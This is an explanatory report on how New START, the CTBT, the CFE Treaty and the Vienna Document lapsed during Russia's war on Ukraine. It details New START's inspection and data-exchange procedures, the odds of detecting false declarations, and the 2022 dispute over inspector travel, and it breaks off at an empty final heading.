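# Suspension of strategic arms control during Russia's war on Ukraine

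## The agreements and the order in which they lapsed

The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025) defines arms control broadly as military cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely, contain it if it occurs, and lower the cost of preparing for it. When Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, it still belonged to four agreements that limited its forces or opened them to outside scrutiny: New START, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) and the Vienna Document. By February 2026, Russia had left the CFE, withdrawn its ratification of the CTBT and stopped carrying out most of the Vienna Document. New START, the last treaty capping US and Russian nuclear forces, had expired.

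The parts of these agreements lapsed at different times. Under New START, inspections stopped in 2020 and never resumed, and the exchange of data ended in early 2023, but both governments continued to say they were observing the treaty's warhead limits until it expired about three years later. Why did checking stop before the limits did, and what does that order imply for international agreements on artificial intelligence if the states that sign them later find themselves on opposite sides of a war? Proposals for AI agreements often combine the same two parts, a cap on training compute (the amount of computation used to train an AI model) and a way for states to check each other's declarations.

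### The four agreements

Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed **New START**, a legally binding treaty between the United States and Russia, in Prague on 8 April 2010. The US Senate approved it by 71 votes to 26, both houses of the Russian parliament followed in January 2011, and it entered into force on 5 February 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022). Article II limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers (U.S. State Department, *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, 2010). The treaty covered strategic, or long-range, weapons and did not limit shorter-range nuclear weapons or warheads in storage. Each missile counted for the warheads actually mounted on it, but each bomber counted as one warhead, although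 a bomber can carry 16 to 20, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* (2026).

The treaty also gave each side several ways to check the other. It allowed up to 18 on-site inspections a year. Every six months the two sides had to exchange declarations of their forces at each base, and between exchanges they notified each other of individual changes, such as a missile leaving its factory. They also shared telemetry, the data a missile transmits during a test launch, and promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means (satellites and other remote sensors). Questions about any of this went to the Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC), a US-Russian body that was supposed to meet at least twice a year.

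**The CTBT** bans all nuclear explosions. It opened for signature in 1996, and 188 states had signed it and 179 had ratified it by July 2026, according to CTBTO (2026), the Vienna organisation preparing for the treaty to take effect. It is not yet in force because Article XIV requires ratification by all 44 listed states with nuclear technology, and ratifications are missing from nine of them: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Signatories to the treaty therefore have, at most, a general duty under international law not to defeat its purpose. Over 90 per cent of the 337 facilities of the treaty's International Monitoring System (IMS), a worldwide network of sensor stations and laboratories, are nonetheless already running. On-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty enters into force.

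**The CFE Treaty** capped the number of tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery pieces, combat aircraft and attack helicopters that its members could keep between the Atlantic and the Urals. Sixteen NATO members and six members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, signed it in Paris in November 1990, according to the Kyiv Independent's *NATO suspends European Conventional Armed Forces Treaty after Russia's withdrawal*. Russia and Ukraine became parties after the Soviet Union broke up. The treaty was legally binding and provided for inspections and data exchanges. Russia suspended its participation in 2007, long before the invasion of 2022, and in 2015 stopped attending the Joint Consultative Group, the treaty's equivalent of the BCC, as Meduza's *NATO condemns Russia’s withdrawal from Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2023) recounts.

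**The Vienna Document** covers all 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a security forum spanning North America, Europe and Central Asia. It is politically binding, meaning that governments have promised to carry it out, but a breach does not violate international law. It requires states to be open about their forces but does not limit them. According to the OSCE's *Ensuring military transparency*, which describes the 1999 version, states send each other figures on their troops and major weapons every December, announce large exercises in advance and accept up to three inspections a year. They must also consult when another state asks about unusual military activity, a procedure known as the risk-reduction mechanism. The current version dates from November 2011. States were meant to update it every five years, but Russia has blocked this since 2016,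 according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025).

### Limits and verification measures

A limit restricts what a state may have or do, and a verification measure gives the other parties evidence about whether the state is keeping the limit. New START's cap of 1,550 warheads was a limit, and US inspectors' visits to count the warheads on Russian missiles were a verification measure. Stopping verification changes only what others know about a state's forces, so a state can shut its bases to inspectors and still stay within the cap.

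Limits and transparency measures do not always come together. New START did not cap non-deployed missiles (those not mounted in a launcher), but it required each side to report their locations and let inspectors confirm them. It did not limit new types of missile either, and its telemetry exchange was meant to promote openness, as the Arms Control Association notes. The Vienna Document consists almost entirely of transparency measures with no corresponding limits. The CTBT's monitoring system operates every day, although the treaty's ban on nuclear testing has not entered into force.

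### Suspension, withdrawal, de-ratification and expiry

A state that suspends a treaty stops carrying it out but remains a party to it. President Vladimir Putin announced the suspension of New START on 21 February 2023, and Russia gave formal notice a week later. None of the treaty's sixteen articles provides for suspension. On 14 March 2023 the United States told Russia that the suspension was legally invalid and that Russia remained bound, and the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) calls it a "purported suspension". The United States then withheld its own data and notifications as countermeasures, which are reversible breaches meant to bring a state that has broken its obligations back into compliance. Both governments were now withholding much the same information, but Russia held that its obligations were suspended, while the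 United States held that the treaty still bound both sides and that it could withhold data only because Russia had broken the treaty first.

The United States suspended the CFE treaty outright. It argued in the White House's *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2023) that Russia's withdrawal and its war on another party to the treaty had fundamentally changed the circumstances on which the members' consent was based. International law accepts such a change, within narrow limits, as a reason to stop carrying out a treaty.

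**Withdrawal** ends membership. New START allowed either party to leave on three months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. Because the treaty had only two members, either one's withdrawal would have ended it, but neither state used the clause. The CTBT has a similar clause with six months' notice, according to the Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (2026). Russia withdrew from the CFE Treaty in 2023. Putin signed the law denouncing it in May, and the Russian Foreign Ministry declared the procedure complete at midnight on 7 November, in a statement carried by Interfax's *NATO countries suspend operation of CFE Treaty*. The CFE had many members, so it remained in force among the others. NATO announced the same day that its members in the treaty intended to suspend it, because a situation in which they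 complied and Russia did not "would be unsustainable".

A state de-ratifies a treaty when it withdraws its ratification but keeps its signature. Signing a treaty of this kind declares an intention, and the state consents to be bound only when it ratifies. Russia withdrew its ratification of the CTBT in November 2023 but remained a signatory, which put it in the same formal position as the United States. The treaty was not in force, so the withdrawal ended no obligations that were in effect, but it increased the number of ratifications still needed for it to enter into force. An undated Arms Control Association page lists 36 of the 44 required ratifications, while a later conference declaration published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists 35.

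New START expired on 5 February 2026 without either side having to act, because Article XIV limited the treaty to ten years plus an extension of no more than five. The United States and Russia had agreed on the full extension on 3 February 2021, two days before the treaty would have lapsed. On 22 September 2025, Putin proposed that both sides informally keep to the central limits for another year. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang 2026) reports that the United States never formally replied. On 11 February 2026, the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would stay within the limits for as long as the United States did. Either government can drop such a pledge at any time, without notice or explanation.

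### Timeline, March 2020 to November 2026

| Date | Agreement | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | New START | On-site inspections, by mutual agreement because of COVID-19 | Central limits, data exchange, notifications |
| 3 February 2021 | New START | Nothing (five-year extension agreed) | Central limits, data exchange, notifications |
| 15 December 2021 | Vienna Document | Russia's annual data, after this last submission | Data from most other states |
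| January 2022 | Vienna Document | Russia's implementation, "temporarily", on pandemic grounds | Implementation by most other states |
| February 2022 | Vienna Document | Russia's part in the risk-reduction mechanism, which Ukraine had invoked | Implementation by most other states |
| February 2022 | New START | US-Russian talks on future arms control, after the invasion | Central limits, data exchange, notifications |
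| March 2022 | Vienna Document | Russia's implementation, for good | Implementation by most other states |
| August 2022 | New START | Any return of US inspectors, whom Russia refused | Central limits, data exchange, notifications |
| November 2022 | New START | The planned BCC session, which Russia put off | Central limits, data exchange, notifications |
| 21 February 2023 | New START | Russia's participation, by Putin's announcement | Central limits, by Russian pledge |
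| 28 February 2023 | New START | Russian data and notifications | Central limits; US notifications |
| March 2023 | New START | US data | Central limits; US notifications |
| May 2023 | CFE | Nothing yet (Putin signed the denunciation law) | Russia's formal membership |
| 1 June 2023 | New START | US notifications | Central limits |
| 2 November 2023 | CTBT | Russia's ratification | Russia's signature; the IMS, including stations in Russia |
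| 7 November 2023 | CFE | Russia's membership | The treaty among the other parties |
| 7 December 2023 | CFE | US performance of the treaty | US membership |
| 15 January 2024 | Vienna Document | Russian data for 2024, refused by letter | Russia's quarterly summary messages; data from most other states |
| 22 September 2025 | New START | Nothing (Putin offered to keep the limits for a year after expiry) | Central limits |
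| 5 February 2026 | New START | The treaty, with its central limits | No treaty obligation |
| 11 February 2026 | New START | Nothing further | Russia's conditional pledge to keep the limits |
| 28 September 2026 | New START | Nothing further (the Kremlin complained that replacement talks had not begun) | No treaty obligation |
| November 2026 | New START | Nothing further (US, Russian and Chinese leaders agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks) | No treaty obligation |

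The causes of several of these lapses are disputed. Russia first stopped taking part in the Vienna Document citing the pandemic, and the German Foreign Office dates its permanent retreat to March 2022, after the invasion. In a letter of January 2024, Russia gave another reason, that several states had already stopped implementing the document towards Russia. The U.S. State Department's *2025 Arms Control Treaty Compliance Report* (2025) records both that letter and an official COVID-19 pause on visits to Russia that was still in place at the end of 2024. The halt to New START inspections also had two causes. The United States and Russia agreed on it in 2020, and Russia rebuffed American efforts to end it in the second half of 2022, according to *The End of New START*, a fact sheet from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit.

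Since New START expired, the two governments have exchanged public statements but have opened no negotiations on a successor. On 5 August 2026, six months after expiry, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) cited a source who said that there was no dialogue between the two countries and that Russia had no interest in making further offers. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). In November Russia's military allies formally expressed regret that the limits had not outlived the treaty, according to *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The agreement on reducing nuclear risks came later that month at a summit in Shenzhen, which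 Blinova (2026) covered in Sputnik's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*.

The war was still going on in late 2026. In November, the United States helped broker another prisoner exchange, but there was no sign of a wider peace, CBS News reported in *U.S. brokers another Russia-Ukraine prisoner swap*. On 6 December, the Ukrainian Air Force counted 127 Russian drones launched overnight, according to *Russian attacks kill 13 and injure 62 over past day* (Culverwell, 2026).

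## How New START forces were checked

Under New START, the United States and Russia told each other what strategic forces they had and where they kept them, and each side had ways to check the other's report. Most of the working rules were in a ten-part Protocol and its annexes, not in the treaty's sixteen articles. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, Part Two of the Protocol covered the data the sides had to share, Part Four notifications, Part Five inspections and Part Seven telemetry. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes the same arrangement in earlier treaties between Washington and Moscow. Under those treaties, the two governments reported their weapons to each other, then checked the reports with satellites and with inspectors, who mostly took simple measurements.

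### Declarations, notifications and identifiers

The data exchange was the only measure that gave each side a complete count of the other's forces, as of a fixed date. Each government had 30 days after every six-month period to send updated figures. According to the U.S. State Department's January 2025 report, the warhead figures had to include the total that counted towards the cap of 1,550, separate totals for land-based intercontinental missiles (ICBMs) and submarine-launched missiles (SLBMs), and the number on missiles at each base.

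These figures were also more accurate than those under START I, the 1991 treaty that New START replaced, because START I's counting rules overstated the number of warheads in service. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*, the last START I data exchange, in July 2009, listed over 5,900 deployed U.S. warheads, while the Pentagon put the number below 2,200.

Because the six-monthly counts soon went out of date, the two sides also notified each other of changes in between. When a missile moved or changed from deployed to non-deployed, its owner had to report it. The other side could then adjust its estimate of deployed warheads, because the warheads on that missile changed status with it. The State Department gives the examples of an ICBM going into a storage facility and a submarine entering long-term maintenance after its missiles have been removed. Each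 side also gave notice before launching a ballistic missile and declared new missile variants and facilities, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), an article in the American Journal of International Law.

Unique identifiers linked these messages to individual missiles and bombers. Under the *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty*, each government used its own technology to mark every ICBM, SLBM and heavy bomber with a code that it could never change. The code went on a missile's first stage and on its canister or container. For a deployed missile, it also went on or near the launcher, where inspectors could read it. Missiles of the same type look alike, so without the codes one could be swapped for another without changing a base's total. The codes let inspectors match each missile to its database entry and follow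 it from base to base.

### Telemetry, satellites and the BCC

Telemetry showed how a missile performed in flight, which inspectors at a base could not observe. The sides exchanged it by mutual agreement and in equal amounts. Within the first 120 days of each year, they were supposed to decide in the BCC, the treaty's consultative body, how many of the previous year's launches to share data on. The central limits did not depend on missile performance, so telemetry did less than any other measure to show whether a side was keeping within them.

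Article X forbade each side to interfere with satellites and other national technical means or to hide its forces from them. Satellites could look anywhere at any time, whereas inspectors could visit only sites that the host had declared, then or in the past. Finding a secret missile base would therefore have depended on satellites and spies. Baker reviewed a different set of agreements, under which international inspectors who concentrated on declared nuclear facilities repeatedly failed to find undeclared ones.

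In the Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC), either side could ask the other to explain an apparent discrepancy. Under the annex, the sides also raised practical matters there, such as a disputed piece of inspection equipment or a redrawn coastline on the map of a submarine base. They could also adjust the Protocol through the BCC, and one BCC agreement modified the procedure for exchanging telemetry.

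### Two types of inspection

New START reduced the nine types of inspection in START I to two. Each side could make 18 inspections a year, of which up to ten could be Type One inspections of bases with deployed weapons (ICBM, submarine and air bases). The rest were Type Two inspections of places such as storage and repair facilities, test ranges and sites where a state destroyed or converted its weapons.

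Type Two inspections helped verify compliance with the caps on launchers. A state could reduce its count by destroying a silo, or by converting a submarine's launch tube so that it could no longer fire a ballistic missile, and the other side needed to confirm the change. Inspectors checked a destroyed silo's coordinates and examined its remains. In a converted tube, they took measurements and confirmed that the parts needed for a launch were missing. They also read the identifiers on stored missiles, which Type One inspectors saw only at operational bases.

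### A Type One inspection from notice to departure

Before an American team inspected a Russian base with missiles in silos, for example, the United States notified Russia that inspectors were coming. Russia then approved the flight plan for the team's aircraft, which flew under the call sign START and a number, with odd hundreds for American flights and even hundreds for Russian ones. Russia did not yet know where the inspectors would go.

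At the point of entry, Russian escorts examined the team's equipment and could impound anything that might serve a purpose other than inspection. The permitted items were tape measures, flashlights, magnetic compasses, pocket calculators, tamper-proof seals, dosimeters and a set of neutron detectors. Within four hours of arriving, the team leader named the type of inspection and the base to be inspected.

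Russia then had one hour to freeze the base. It could not move missiles, mobile launchers or large closed containers off the site, or open silo doors. It also could not start mounting or removing reentry vehicles, the cone-shaped shells that each carry one warhead back through the atmosphere. The freeze kept Russia from altering its missiles to match its declaration once it knew which base the inspectors had picked.

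At the base, the Russian side declared the number of reentry vehicles on each deployed missile, and the inspectors then chose one missile. Because the Russian side did not know in advance which missile they would choose, it could not be truthful about only that one. The freeze then lifted for the rest of the base but stayed on the chosen silo until the inspectors reached it. From their arrival until the end of the count, the Russian side could not remove any reentry vehicles from the missile.

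The inspectors first confirmed that they were at the right silo, using a satellite receiver that the host had supplied and that they had tested and sealed at the point of entry. The reading had to match the declared coordinates to within 12 seconds of latitude and longitude, or about 370 metres from north to south. The host's crew then opened the silo door while the inspectors watched, normally from no more than 50 metres away. The inspectors had the right to keep the silo's rim in continuous view, and then to follow the vehicle carrying away the missile's front section, which holds the reentry vehicles. If any other vehicle or container entered or left the area, the escorts had to show that it held no reentry vehicles.

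The crew could prepare the front section out of the inspectors' sight. If the crew used an enclosed room, the inspectors searched it beforehand and then watched or sealed the exits. The host could cover each reentry vehicle to conceal its design. Inspectors could look at the covers in advance and measure the rigid ones, which made it harder to hide two warheads under one cover. Each inspector then had up to 15 minutes to view the front section from no more than five metres away and count the covered shapes. The declaration passed if the count matched the number the host had declared for that missile.

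Sometimes the front section also carried objects that the host declared non-nuclear. The host had to prove this to the inspectors and could use a neutron detector to do so, since warheads give off neutrons. The escorts took two background readings at least 50 metres away, averaged them, and set the threshold at the average plus four times its square root. With a background of 100 counts, the threshold was 140. Random counts usually vary by about the square root of their average, so chance alone would rarely push a non-nuclear object over the threshold. An object counted as non-nuclear if its reading was at or below the threshold. A higher reading went into the inspection report. The sides had agreed in the BCC on other multipliers for readings taken with the object still on the missile.

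After the count, the inspectors could search the viewing area again for warheads that the crew might have set aside. They could also inspect the base's maintenance facility and read the identifiers on any non-deployed missiles. If the inspectors had a question about an object, the escorts photographed it with the host's camera, and both sides signed the prints. The photographs went into the report, where each side could also record complaints about the other's conduct. The team then returned to the point of entry or went straight to a second site, in which case the host had to get it there within 24 hours.

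The inspectors needed only to establish that there were no more covered cones than the host had declared. They did not confirm that the cones contained nuclear warheads. New START counted every reentry vehicle on a deployed missile as one warhead, so the host gained nothing by mounting fakes.

### The odds of catching a false declaration

Each Type One inspection at a missile base tested a single missile. Suppose that a share f of a country's deployed missiles carries more warheads than it has declared, and that inspectors check n missiles at random. Each check misses the cheating with probability 1 − f, and all n checks miss it with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of catching at least one overloaded missile is therefore:

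1 − (1 − f)^n

The table gives the results for one year of ten inspections and for three years at that rate, along with the number of overloaded missiles in an illustrative force of 400.

| Share of missiles with undeclared warheads | Overloaded missiles out of 400 | Chance of discovery in one year (n = 10) | Chance of discovery in three years (n = 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 10% | 26% |
| 5% | 20 | 40% | 79% |
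| 10% | 40 | 65% | 96% |
| 25% | 100 | 94% | over 99.9% |

The calculation assumes that every missile is equally likely to be chosen, that the inspectors spend all ten inspections on missiles and none on bombers, that they never miscount, and that the host cannot remove the extra warheads in time. Real inspectors might do better than chance if intelligence pointed them to a suspect base, or worse if the host put its extra warheads at bases they seldom visited. The formula also treats the checks as independent, so the same missile could be drawn twice. If the inspectors instead check ten different missiles out of 400, of which 20 are overloaded, the chance of discovery rises only from 40.1 to 40.5 per cent.

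By 1 February 2023, the two sides had carried out 328 on-site inspections, sent 25,449 notifications, made 42 data exchanges and held 19 meetings of the Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC), according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty*. Each country could make 18 inspections a year, which allowed a combined 324 in the roughly nine years before inspections paused for the pandemic in March 2020. The total is therefore consistent with both sides using their full allowance. Russia refused to let inspections resume in 2022. Notifications averaged almost six a day over the treaty's first twelve years. The BCC met less often than the treaty's standard of twice a year, but the Protocol allowed the sides to agree on fewer sessions.

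Ten checks a year will probably miss a small violation, but a small violation also brings little advantage. In the force of 400 missiles, putting one extra warhead on each of 20 missiles adds 20 warheads, or 1.3 per cent of the cap, and has a 60 per cent chance of going undetected for a year. Adding 100 warheads this way would mean overloading 100 missiles, which the inspectors would almost certainly discover. The host could instead load five extra warheads on each of 20 missiles, adding the same 100 warheads with a 40 per cent risk of discovery, but only if it had enough missiles with that much spare room.

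Even a modest risk of discovery can deter cheating, because the loss from exposure may be much larger than the gain from success. Let p be the chance of discovery, G the value of the hidden warheads if nobody finds them, and L the loss from being caught. Cheating is worthwhile on average only if (1 − p)G is larger than pL. At p = 40 per cent, it is not worthwhile if L is more than one and a half times G. Twenty warheads on top of 1,550 are worth little, while exposure could lead the other side to leave the treaty and load its own stored warheads. The State Department also says that the risk of detection through inspections can deter Russia from issuing false declarations. Huber (2026), in *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation*, calculates a similar risk for a proposed search for nuclear weapons hidden among satellites. Inspecting a random tenth of a large constellation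 would give a party that hid five warheads a 37 per cent risk of discovery. Such a risk is less of a deterrent to a government that expects the treaty to collapse anyway, because it has less to lose from exposure.

### What satellites could not supply

Baker gives SALT I (1972) and the Moscow Treaty (2002) as examples of earlier agreements that relied on satellites alone, without inspections. Satellites can count silos, submarines and bombers on the ground, but not the warheads on a missile, which are hidden under its nose cone and usually inside a closed silo or a submarine's launch tube. A side that relied on satellites could therefore check the 700 and 800 limits much more easily than the 1,550-warhead limit.

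The State Department reported in January 2025 that the treaty's verification measures had provided information that national technical means could not provide on their own. Without the data exchange, it explained, the United States had no declared number of warheads to start from. Without notifications, the United States lost a main source of information on which weapons Russia had destroyed or converted. Without Type One inspections, it no longer received missile-by-missile declarations at each base and could not confirm the number of warheads on up to ten missiles a year. The department could still rule out a large violation in 2024, but not a small one.

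The department did not claim that inspections would have established Russia's exact number of warheads. Some uncertainty would have remained even if inspections, data exchanges and notifications had resumed, because an inspection checked only one missile at one base on one day. The estimate for the rest of the force still depended on Russian declarations and American intelligence.

Americans disagreed about whether this verification was enough. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START and Verification* (2011), Admiral Mike Mullen, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, testified that he was "very comfortable with the verification regime". The Heritage Foundation's *New START* argued that smaller forces call for stricter verification, and that the negotiators had agreed to a system unsuited to low numbers. The detection odds support part of that criticism,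 since ten checks a year would probably miss a handful of overloaded missiles. But a handful of such missiles would matter little when each side has about 1,500 warheads. The objection would be stronger under a treaty that allowed only a few hundred.

Baker found no known major failure in the verification systems of New START, START I and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and those systems detected the few known serious attempts at cheating. This record is somewhat reassuring, but it leaves out any violation that nobody discovered.

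The last New START data exchanges showed a combined 2,893 deployed U.S. and Russian warheads, according to *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026), but the treaty's checks did not extend to warheads outside its limits. These included the stored strategic warheads that a government would use to overload its missiles. Inspectors had no right to count them in storage, and could detect them only after the host had mounted them on a missile that they then happened to choose for inspection.

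## Flights, visas and the refusal of inspections in 2022

To count warheads at missile bases, inspectors had to fly to the other country, as both sides' inspectors routinely did from 2011 to early 2020. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments closed their airspace to Russian aircraft, and direct flights between Russia and the United States stopped. In August 2022, Russia gave these restrictions as its main reason for closing its nuclear sites to American inspectors. The United States replied that Russian inspectors could still make the trip.

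### What an inspection trip required

Under the *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty*, each government gave the other a list of the aircraft types that would carry its inspectors, and the recipient had ten days to object. Each side then issued standing diplomatic clearance numbers for the other's inspection aircraft, so that teams did not have to negotiate entry for every visit. The host still had to approve each flight plan. The aircraft landed at an agreed point of entry with a crew of no more than ten. Inspectors and crew needed visas, and the host could reject individuals, such as an inspector with a criminal conviction there. The host provided meals, lodging and vehicles, but the aircraft's commander had to pay for its servicing.

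These rules bound only the United States and Russia, so a third country such as Canada or Germany did not have to let a Russian inspection aircraft fly over it or refuel there, or let the crew through its airports. This mattered little until the last days of February 2022, when the European Union, Britain and Canada closed their airspace to Russian aircraft. The United States followed in early March.

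| What a Russian team needed | Who had to provide it | What changed in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Entry to US airspace | United States | A general ban on Russian aircraft, though the inspection aircraft kept their standing clearance numbers |
| Overflight on the way | Countries on the route | US allies closed their airspace |
| A point of entry | United States | No known change |
| US visas for inspectors and crew | United States | Disputed |
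| Transit visas | Countries on the route | Tougher requirements, according to Russia |
| Fuel and landing services on the way | Countries on the route | Not available in countries that had closed their airspace |
| A way to pay for servicing | Russia, through foreign banks or cards | Sanctions on Russian banks; Visa and Mastercard left Russia |

American inspectors did not face the same difficulties. The countries between the United States and Russia still admitted American aircraft, and Russia controlled the rest of the route.

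### From the pandemic pause to the exemption

On 25 February 2020, shortly before the COVID-19 pause that March, Russia gave the United States its last notice that it was sending an inspection team, according to the U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023). The two sides began talks in mid-2021 on how to resume inspections but could not reach an agreement, the Arms Control Association reports. Few details of these talks are public. When Russia refused inspections in August 2022, the State Department said only that it kept discussions about carrying out the treaty confidential, as Bugos (2022) reported in *Russia Further Pauses New START Inspections*. The talks began more than half a year before the invasion, so closed airspace cannot explain why they produced no agreement before then.

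In June 2022 the United States declined to renew the pause on inspections and told Russia it was ready to host Russian inspectors. In August it notified Russia that it intended to carry out an inspection. Russia responded by exempting all its facilities from inspection.

Russia exempted its facilities from inspections on 8 August 2022. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry statement on the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction* (2022), timed 19:29 that day, announced that the ministry had notified Washington the same day. *Russia notifies US it is exempting its facilities from inspections* (2022), a report by the Russian state news agency TASS, gives the same date. *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty*, which relies on a State Department report of January 2023, instead puts the American notice on 8 August and Russia's exemption on 9 August.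 The time difference does not explain the discrepancy, because 19:29 in Moscow was 12:29 in Washington. The American notice came first, as SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, also reports, so it probably went out earlier on 8 August, or on 7 August if the one-day gap is correct.

On 9 August the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, blamed an American "provocation", according to JURIST's *Russia halts nuclear arms inspections under New START treaty with US* (2022). Russia complained that the United States had tried to restart inspections "without prior arrangement" while the travel problems remained unsolved. The treaty did not require such an arrangement once the pause had lapsed. Still, the American notice came after about a year of talks that had failed to produce agreement on how to restart, and US officials must have known that Russia was likely to object.

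The refusal did not affect the parts of the treaty that required no travel. Bugos counted 24,296 notifications exchanged under the treaty by 18 August 2022. By 1 February 2023 the two sides had sent another 1,153, or almost seven a day, slightly more than the treaty's long-run average. They also exchanged data on their forces in September 2022.

### The temporary exemption clause

Russia relied on paragraph 5 of Section I of Part Five of the Protocol, which, according to the Russian Foreign Ministry, allows a party to exempt facilities from inspection temporarily, in exceptional cases and for purposes not inconsistent with the treaty. Russia applied it to every facility open to inspection, including those where it might hold exhibitions to show the other side a weapon or a converted launcher. The ministry argued that the United States wanted to resume inspections on terms that gave it "unilateral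 advantages", since Americans could reach Russia but Russians could not reach the United States. It said it wanted to restore equality between the parties, and promised to cancel the exemption as soon as the two sides had solved the travel problems.

The State Department replied that the clause was meant for specific conditions at specific facilities, and that Russia had named none. By this interpretation, Russia could have used the clause if, for example, a fuel leak had made one missile base unsafe to visit. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START* records that the department, in its report, called Russia's use of the clause "an invalid invocation".

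The two conditions Russia cited, an exceptional case and a purpose consistent with the treaty, do not restrict the clause to single sites. The American reading therefore rests mostly on the rest of the treaty, which supports it better than it supports Russia's reading. Paragraph 1 of the same section obliges each party to facilitate inspections, and Article XI gives the other party the right to conduct them, as the U.S. State Department points out. Neither provision would have much effect if a party could close all of its sites for as long as it considered travel conditions unequal. Moreover, the obstacles Russia described were in foreign airspace and at foreign consulates, whereas the exemption covered bases in Russia where nothing had changed.

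Russia could have argued instead that the United States had broken the treaty first by blocking Russian inspections, and that closing its own sites was a countermeasure. But much of the closed airspace belonged to countries that had no obligations under New START, so its closure was not an American breach. By invoking the exemption clause, Russia could close its bases to inspectors while still claiming to follow the treaty, and in August it insisted that it remained fully committed to New START. Either government could have raised the dispute in the BCC, but the commission could not impose a decision. The exemption lasted until Russia suspended the whole treaty in February 2023.

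### How far the obstacles were real

Entry to the United States was probably the easiest part of the trip for Russian inspectors. The U.S. State Department's *Russian Noncompliance with and Invalid Suspension of the New START Treaty* (March 2023) said that the inspectors held the necessary visas, that their aircraft had "viable air routes" and that no sanctions prevented Russia from using its inspection rights. The claim about visas has some independent support, because in June 2023 the United States cancelled visas it had already issued to Russian inspectors, along with their aircraft's clearance numbers. It also denied pending visa applications, so some Russians did not yet have visas.

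The two American fact sheets, both from 2023, do not show how many inspectors and crew members held valid visas in August 2022. Russia's own complaints offer some evidence. Bugos reported that Russia had protested about visa and airspace problems with both the United States and its allies, but in its statement of 8 August the Russian Foreign Ministry complained about visas for transit countries and did not mention American visas.

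The closure of US allies' airspace to Russian aircraft was a real obstacle, and Washington could not remove it alone. Russia said it had raised the matter with the countries concerned and received no answer, but it did not name them or say when it had asked. Their governments could have made exceptions for inspection flights. Russia's 18 inspections a year required at most 18 round trips, and fewer if a team visited two sites on one trip. Allowing so few flights, for a treaty these governments supported, would have done little to weaken their sanctions. The United States could have pressed its allies to agree, but there is no public record of whether it did.

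Russia could also have avoided allied airspace by flying over international waters, which requires no government's permission. An aircraft leaving the Russian Far East can cross the Bering Sea to Alaska without entering a third country's airspace. This route is much longer for a team based in Moscow and might have required a refuelling stop in Alaska. The annex already allowed a party to add a new type of aircraft to its list or move a point of entry on its own territory. Either change took effect three months after the party notified the other side, unless the other side objected to the aircraft. If Russia's listed aircraft lacked the range for a detour, it could have proposed a longer-range type in March 2022 and had it available by June. The United States could have offered an entry point in Alaska. Neither government is known to have proposed either change.

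Commercial flights were another option, according to the State Department, although the inspectors would have had to change planes in a third country because direct flights had stopped. Russia complained about transit visas, but Turkey and the United Arab Emirates still had flights to both countries in 2022 and admitted Russian citizens without a visa. The inspectors would not necessarily have had to carry their neutron detectors, since the annex allowed each side to store equipment at the host's point of entry under its own locks and seals. Commercial travel would have been slower and less convenient than a dedicated aircraft. Russia could fairly have objected to it as a permanent arrangement, but as a temporary one it would have allowed inspections to restart.

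Fuel and payment may have caused difficulties, but Russia did not mention either in August. Sanctions had cut off major Russian banks, and bank cards issued in Russia no longer worked abroad, so an aircraft commander might have struggled to pay for servicing at an American airport. The United States could have solved this by authorising a payment or by covering the bill and settling it later.

COVID-19 was the weakest of Russia's reasons. The Foreign Ministry cited more than 120,000 new cases and 300 to 400 deaths a day in the United States, and said the health of inspectors came first. The disease was still a risk, but by then the United States had eased its restrictions and was prepared to receive inspectors. Both sides could also have tested the teams and their escorts. Russia also continued its pandemic pause on Vienna Document visits long after most of the world had stopped restricting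 travel.

Russia did not test any of the American assurances. The State Department said in June 2023 that Russia had sent no notice of an inspection since February 2020. Russia could have answered the notice of 8 August with one of its own, naming an aircraft, a route and a list of inspectors. If the United States or one of its allies had turned the flight away, Russia would have had a documented case that it could not exercise its rights. Russian officials might reply that it made no sense to send an aircraft on a route they expected to be closed, or to accept long detours while American teams flew straight in. These would have been good reasons to press for a travel arrangement, and perhaps to delay inspections for some weeks while the two sides worked one out, but they do not justify closing every site without a date for reopening.

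### How Russia's reasons changed

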